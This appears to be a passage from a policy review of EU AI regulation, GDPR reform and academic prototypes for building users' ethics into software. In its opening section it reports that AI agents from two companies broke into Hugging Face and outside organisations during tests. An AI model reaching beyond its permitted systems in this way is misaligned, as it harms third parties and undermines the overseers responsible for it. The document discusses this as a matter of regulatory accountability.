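The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests were made on 24 August and that supervision before then was very cooperative.

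The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

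Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they meant to run simulated tests, and that an accidental internet connection doesn't turn a simulation into a real-world trial.

The Commission's second argument rests on the duty of makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the act expressly says include risks that stem from a model's development. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks fairly strong for a model that was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test, but weaker for an unreleased one, because the maker can say that its duties hadn't begun.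 If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the law has a large gap, since a model can evidently do damage before its release.

### The fight over the GDPR

The other half of the Commission's package would amend the GDPR, and it is still a proposal in December 2026. The member states agreed their position on 21 October. Parliament has not yet agreed its own, and negotiations can't begin until it does.

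The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. The member states rejected this change, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, also rejected it. Inverardi relied on a 2015 opinion from the same office. The member states did accept wider use of sensitive data for developing AI, with added safeguards. They would also let websites use cookies without consent to provide a service, measure audiences or keep devices secure, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

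The Commission's proposal would also loosen Article 22 by letting a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Companies could then argue much more easily that automation was "necessary". This change matters more to Inverardi's argument than the cookie changes do.

Supporters want lower costs. The whole package is meant to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026), or about €11 for each person in the EU. Some in business found even the original proposal timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that it leaves enforcement to the same authorities who turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, considers the member states' position a step in entirely the wrong direction (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

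The privacy group noyb called the proposal "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. Turki (2026) points out in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment, and cites a European Trade Union Institute study which found that it would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights at work.

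### What the rules cost

Two studies provide decent evidence that the GDPR has been expensive. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing, which the researchers treat as equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half.

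The first finding is partly the law working as intended. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more data than they need, so a drop in storage hurts firms but quite possibly benefits the people whose data they held. The second is harder to dismiss. Some of the lost apps presumably relied on data they shouldn't have had, but with half as many new apps arriving, some of the missing ones must have been apps that people would have liked. Neither study puts a value on the privacy that users gained, so we can't tell from them whether the law was worth it.

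In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon replies instead that competitiveness requires good regulation, because people invest and trade where they can trust the rules. Berjon thinks a few of the Commission's amendments would simplify matters but more would backfire. The general point is plausible, but it fits this law badly. Most banners in the 2024 sample still violated it, and rules don't create much trust when careful firms pay to comply and careless ones ignore them.

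### Whose ethics the law protects

Almost everything above is hard ethics in Inverardi's sense. Consent is the partial exception, because here the law protects a small part of a user's soft ethics, in which Inverardi includes privacy preferences. When someone refuses tracking, the website must legally comply, whatever the person's reasons.

The rights European law gives people don't extend to how a machine behaves towards others. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a rejected borrower contest a lender's automated decision, but gives nobody a right to a system that shares their values. Under the AI Act's oversight rules, the person who can stop a system will usually work for the organisation that uses it, so a job applicant assessed by the system has no say in its ethics, even though someone supervises it. None of these laws requires the software in Inverardi's queue example to let someone give up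 their place to an older lady.

One proposal came close to Inverardi's idea of something that mediates between user and system. The Commission's proposed GDPR amendments included an article that would let people set their privacy choices once, for instance in a browser, and require websites to respect them. A Council compromise of June 2026 deleted this article and the other new articles on cookie consent, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. iubenda, which sells consent-banner software, said the deletion would significantly reduce the risk to its industry if it held.

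## Prototypes, user surveys and studies of developers

No European law requires producers to build users' ethics into their systems, so most attempts to do it have come from researchers. Inverardi's essay left three engineering problems open: learning what a person's soft ethics are, combining them with rules that every system must obey, and handling users who disagree. Much of the work on them comes from Inverardi's circle at the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute, both in L'Aquila. Most of the people testing the idea therefore already believe in it, though they have been fairly frank about what didn't work.

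The main project is EXOSOUL. In *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen’s Ethics and Privacy*, Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) proposed a "software exoskeleton", a program that stands between a person and the digital world and changes or blocks interactions that go against that person's ethics. In a 2022 version of the design, a new user gets a default ethical profile by filling in a questionnaire. When a website or app later raises an ethical question, the program looks up the answer in the profile and fills in the form or acts accordingly. The user confirms each choice, which seems much like answering a consent banner unless the program's guesses are very good. The exoskeleton also needs producers to give their systems an interface it can connect to, which Inverardi (2021) listed among the unsolved problems in a set of slides. In *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*,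 Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) wrote that the project had been running for more than ten years, and still described the exoskeleton as something it "aims at building".

### Learning a person's soft ethics

Privacy preferences look like the easiest part. In *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022), EXOSOUL researchers applied machine learning to data from a fitness study. They found that a few generic questions were enough to sort people into privacy profiles and recommend settings to them.

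Ethics in general has been harder. In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues gave a 15-minute questionnaire to 330 students at L'Aquila, aged about 20 on average, and kept 317 after removing outliers. It measured their idealism, relativism, honesty, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, narcissism and respect for norms, using statements such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way". Software then grouped students with similar scores. One analysis produced two groups, 210 "virtuous" students and 107 "opportunists", while another produced four, adding "legalists" and "sensible" students.

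The researchers did not observe students' digital behaviour, which they say these profiles predict. Instead, they asked ten more questions in the same questionnaire, for example about using a friend's photo without permission, running unlicensed software and reading privacy policies. Opportunists admitted to more violations and less caution. According to calculations from the published statistics, a student's group accounts for about 8% of the variation in answers about privacy violations, 9% for copyright and 2% for caution. If you picked one student at random from each group, the opportunist would report more privacy violations about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance. Using four groups barely improved on this. The paper also reports that a statistical test put 98.7% of students in the right group, but the test used the same scores that had created the groups.

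The choice of behaviours is a bigger problem. Running unlicensed software is normally illegal, and using other people's personal information without permission often is. An exoskeleton that complies with the law would do neither for any user, so a profile that predicts which users would do these things is of little use to it.

A year later, in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) replaced the project's first questionnaire with 13 short scenarios. They did so because the questionnaire had "poor predictive powers" and because they thought its labels passed judgement on people. In one scenario, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Respondents say whether they would stop to help, then rate from 1 to 5 how much four things influenced them: the consequences for others, the consequences for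 themselves, their personal experience, and respect for the law.

Of 122 participants, 88 finished, taking 26 minutes on average. In one scenario, 86% refused to steal fruit from an unattended private park, and they gave respect for the law an average weight of 4.04. Alfieri and colleagues took this as a sign that the scenario worked, but the same people gave personal experience a weight of 4.01. Another scenario asked whether to tell an acquaintance about a damaging lie. The 14 people who would keep quiet rated the consequences for themselves at 4.36, which the researchers read as their main reason, yet they rated personal experience higher, at 4.43. Participants rated personal experience highly in almost every case, and the researchers conceded that this factor was not very informative and planned to split it in two. They didn't test whether the answers predict what people do. They were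 running a larger survey when the paper came out.

*Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026), which Inverardi co-wrote, builds a formal model on this questionnaire. The model turns a person's answers into "dispositions", tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, which a program could apply to situations the person was never asked about. The program would need background knowledge to do this, for instance that a fence is a kind of access control. It might then infer from someone's refusal to take fruit that they would also refuse to open a paywalled article whose lock has failed. The person might not see the two cases as alike, and the paper doesn't test the model with an experiment. Donati and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire's four factors may be too coarse, that it doesn't define when answers are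 consistent, and that words like "steal" (in their own version of the fruit scenario, people "grab one") push people towards an answer.

All this assumes that users have definite preferences. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia on 11 ethical principles in medical, financial and educational AI. They used a choice experiment, which infers what people value from the options they pick. Overall, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. But the largest group, 47% of the sample, showed no particular preference except for responsibility, and Carroll and colleagues call them "ethically disengaged". These people were judging principles for AI products, so they may still have firm views about giving up a place in a queue. If they don't, they would probably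 leave an exoskeleton on the default profile chosen by whoever wrote its software.

### Enforcing rules while a robot runs

The best-tested software handles at least half of the second problem. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, again including Inverardi, built a software layer that monitors a robot as it works and intervenes to keep it within a set of ethical rules. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules for it, each with a default and a list of exceptions. If several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence.

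The rule for training sessions works like this:

1. By default, when the patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.
2. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them instead.
3. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do.
4. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

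If a patient has fallen short, has already been encouraged and is now in pain, all three exceptions apply and the robot calls the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions. The software picked the expected action every time and added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which is quick enough for an exercise class. They also demonstrated the training rule on a real humanoid robot, again without patients, though that prototype can't yet handle timing such as the one-minute rest.

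The 750 successes show that the software applies the rules as written. The evidence that the rules themselves are good comes from four interviews with computing academics, all of whom had published research using the same type of rule. Nurses or patients might have noticed different things.

In the interviews, experts disagreed over a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One considered it a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The team agreed with the first expert. Both views are probably right, since the law can require consent and still leave the patient to decide whether to give it. But someone still has to classify such a rule as hard or soft ethics.

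The nine rules are also the same for every patient. De Sanctis and colleagues say their design would allow rules to vary with a user's values, but they didn't test this. They have shown that a robot can follow ethical rules its designers chose, which is useful, but they haven't yet shown that it can follow its user's ethics.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, think rules fixed in advance will never be enough, because people's ethical preferences differ, change and conflict. They want designers to specify how a system should collect and revise those preferences while it runs, within the limits of the law. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment. Its example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance collecting good data against the privacy of people living nearby and the disturbance to wildlife.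 The word "user" fits those people poorly, because they didn't ask for the drone and have no reason to have filled in an ethical profile for it.

### Negotiating between users

The L'Aquila group has tried to settle disagreements by having machines negotiate. In RobEthiChor, an earlier system by Memon and colleagues, two robots each represent one person and negotiate over something both need, such as a lift. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026), Reichert, Memon and colleagues moved the negotiation inside a single robot.

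In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child and needs a bathroom urgently. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy. Each of them has told the robot, through an app, how much priority different conditions deserve, from 1 to 5. These are the ranks that matter here:

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
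| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The robot argues each side in turn, revealing one condition at a time:

1. Bob interrupted, so his side goes first and reveals that he is elderly. By Alice's ranks this is worth 2, while her own two conditions are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so her side refuses.
2. Alice's side reveals the child. By Bob's ranks this is worth 5, and his own age is worth 4, so his side accepts. The robot carries on to the bathroom.

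Alice's urgency is never mentioned, and neither person learns anything about the other. If neither side accepts, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Legal duties and emergencies override the whole procedure.

Reichert and colleagues tested this on ten invented users, who formed 45 pairs. They tested each pair twice, swapping the roles, which gave 90 cases. The program's decisions all matched the results they had worked out by hand, and each took one to two seconds. As with the exercise robot, these results show that the program follows its own rule. No real person supplied a profile or experienced the robot leaving with somebody else.

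The rule has odd consequences. In her full profile, Alice gives people with health conditions a 5, her highest rank. But if someone with a health condition interrupts her, the robot compares that 5 with her own total of 7 and stays with her. She may well agree that two lesser needs together outweigh a greater one, but she only ranked them, and the robot added up her ranks as if they were quantities.

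When two generous users each want to give way to the other, the robot can end up always going to whoever interrupted. Suppose Alice ranks elderly people at 5 and her own conditions at 1 each, and Bob ranks small children at 5 and old age at 1. If Bob interrupts, Alice's side accepts his first offer, because 5 is more than 2. If Alice interrupts, Bob's side accepts hers, because 5 is more than 1. Reichert and colleagues report that swapping the roles never changed an outcome in their tests, so their ten invented users can't have included a pair like this.

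People could also game it. The robot can check some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that someone is about to miss a flight, which helps with the kind of lying that spoils Inverardi's parking example. But it can't check whether somebody's ranks are sincere. Reichert and colleagues answer that the ranks don't favour their owner, because the robot applies them to everyone, but a father with small children could still benefit by giving small children a 5 and everything else a 1. The researchers assume a cooperative setting for now and leave strategic behaviour to future work. They also leave open what to do with three or more people, where several might agree on who should go first but the person being served might not.

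### What developers do about ethics

Nearly all of the software above comes from universities. Inverardi's essay addresses its list of tasks to computer scientists in general, most of whom work outside universities. There is less evidence about them, and it is older.

In the best-known experiment, from 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software development to test whether the ACM's code of ethics affected their decisions. They found no evidence that it did, as Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) recount in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*. With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and some participants may have chosen well without the code. But the result gives little reason to think that a document telling developers to be ethical, whether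 a code or an essay in the ACM's magazine, will change much by itself.

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but that their AI development practices didn't do it. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently and may decide that it has nothing to do with them. Another respondent thought that AI wasn't yet advanced enough to need much ethical thought. The companies did worry about practical matters that researchers would consider ethical. All five were concerned about whether their developers could understand how the systems worked, but only three had taken clear steps to address this.

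A development lead at a small healthcare firm said that strict regulation had already settled most ethical questions there, so the team thought about them "even less". Vakkuri and colleagues nevertheless concluded that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues. The lead's answer suggests the opposite, since the rules changed what the firm did without anybody having to think about ethics. That may be good enough for hard ethics but is discouraging for soft ethics.

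Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and they predate the AI Act. More recent evidence also suggests that developers have little power, though. Carroll and colleagues cite surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which AI developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to put performance and innovation first. Developers also have few ways to resist that pressure. Doctors can lose their licence for behaving unethically, and can say so when a manager asks for something improper. Corrêa and colleagues point out that software engineers need no licence and that the ACM cannot stop them from working.

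This is a serious difficulty for Inverardi's essay, because a developer who agrees with all of it still needs an employer willing to pay for an interface to users' ethics. Carroll and colleagues make a commercial case much like the essay's, arguing that people are more willing to use AI they consider ethical. But by their own figures, nearly half of potential customers have no particular ethical preference beyond responsibility, which weakens that case. A legal duty to offer the interface, like the Commission's deleted proposal on browser privacy settings, would probably work better. Developers would then build it for the same reason the healthcare firm followed its regulations, and users who cared could connect an exoskeleton of their own.
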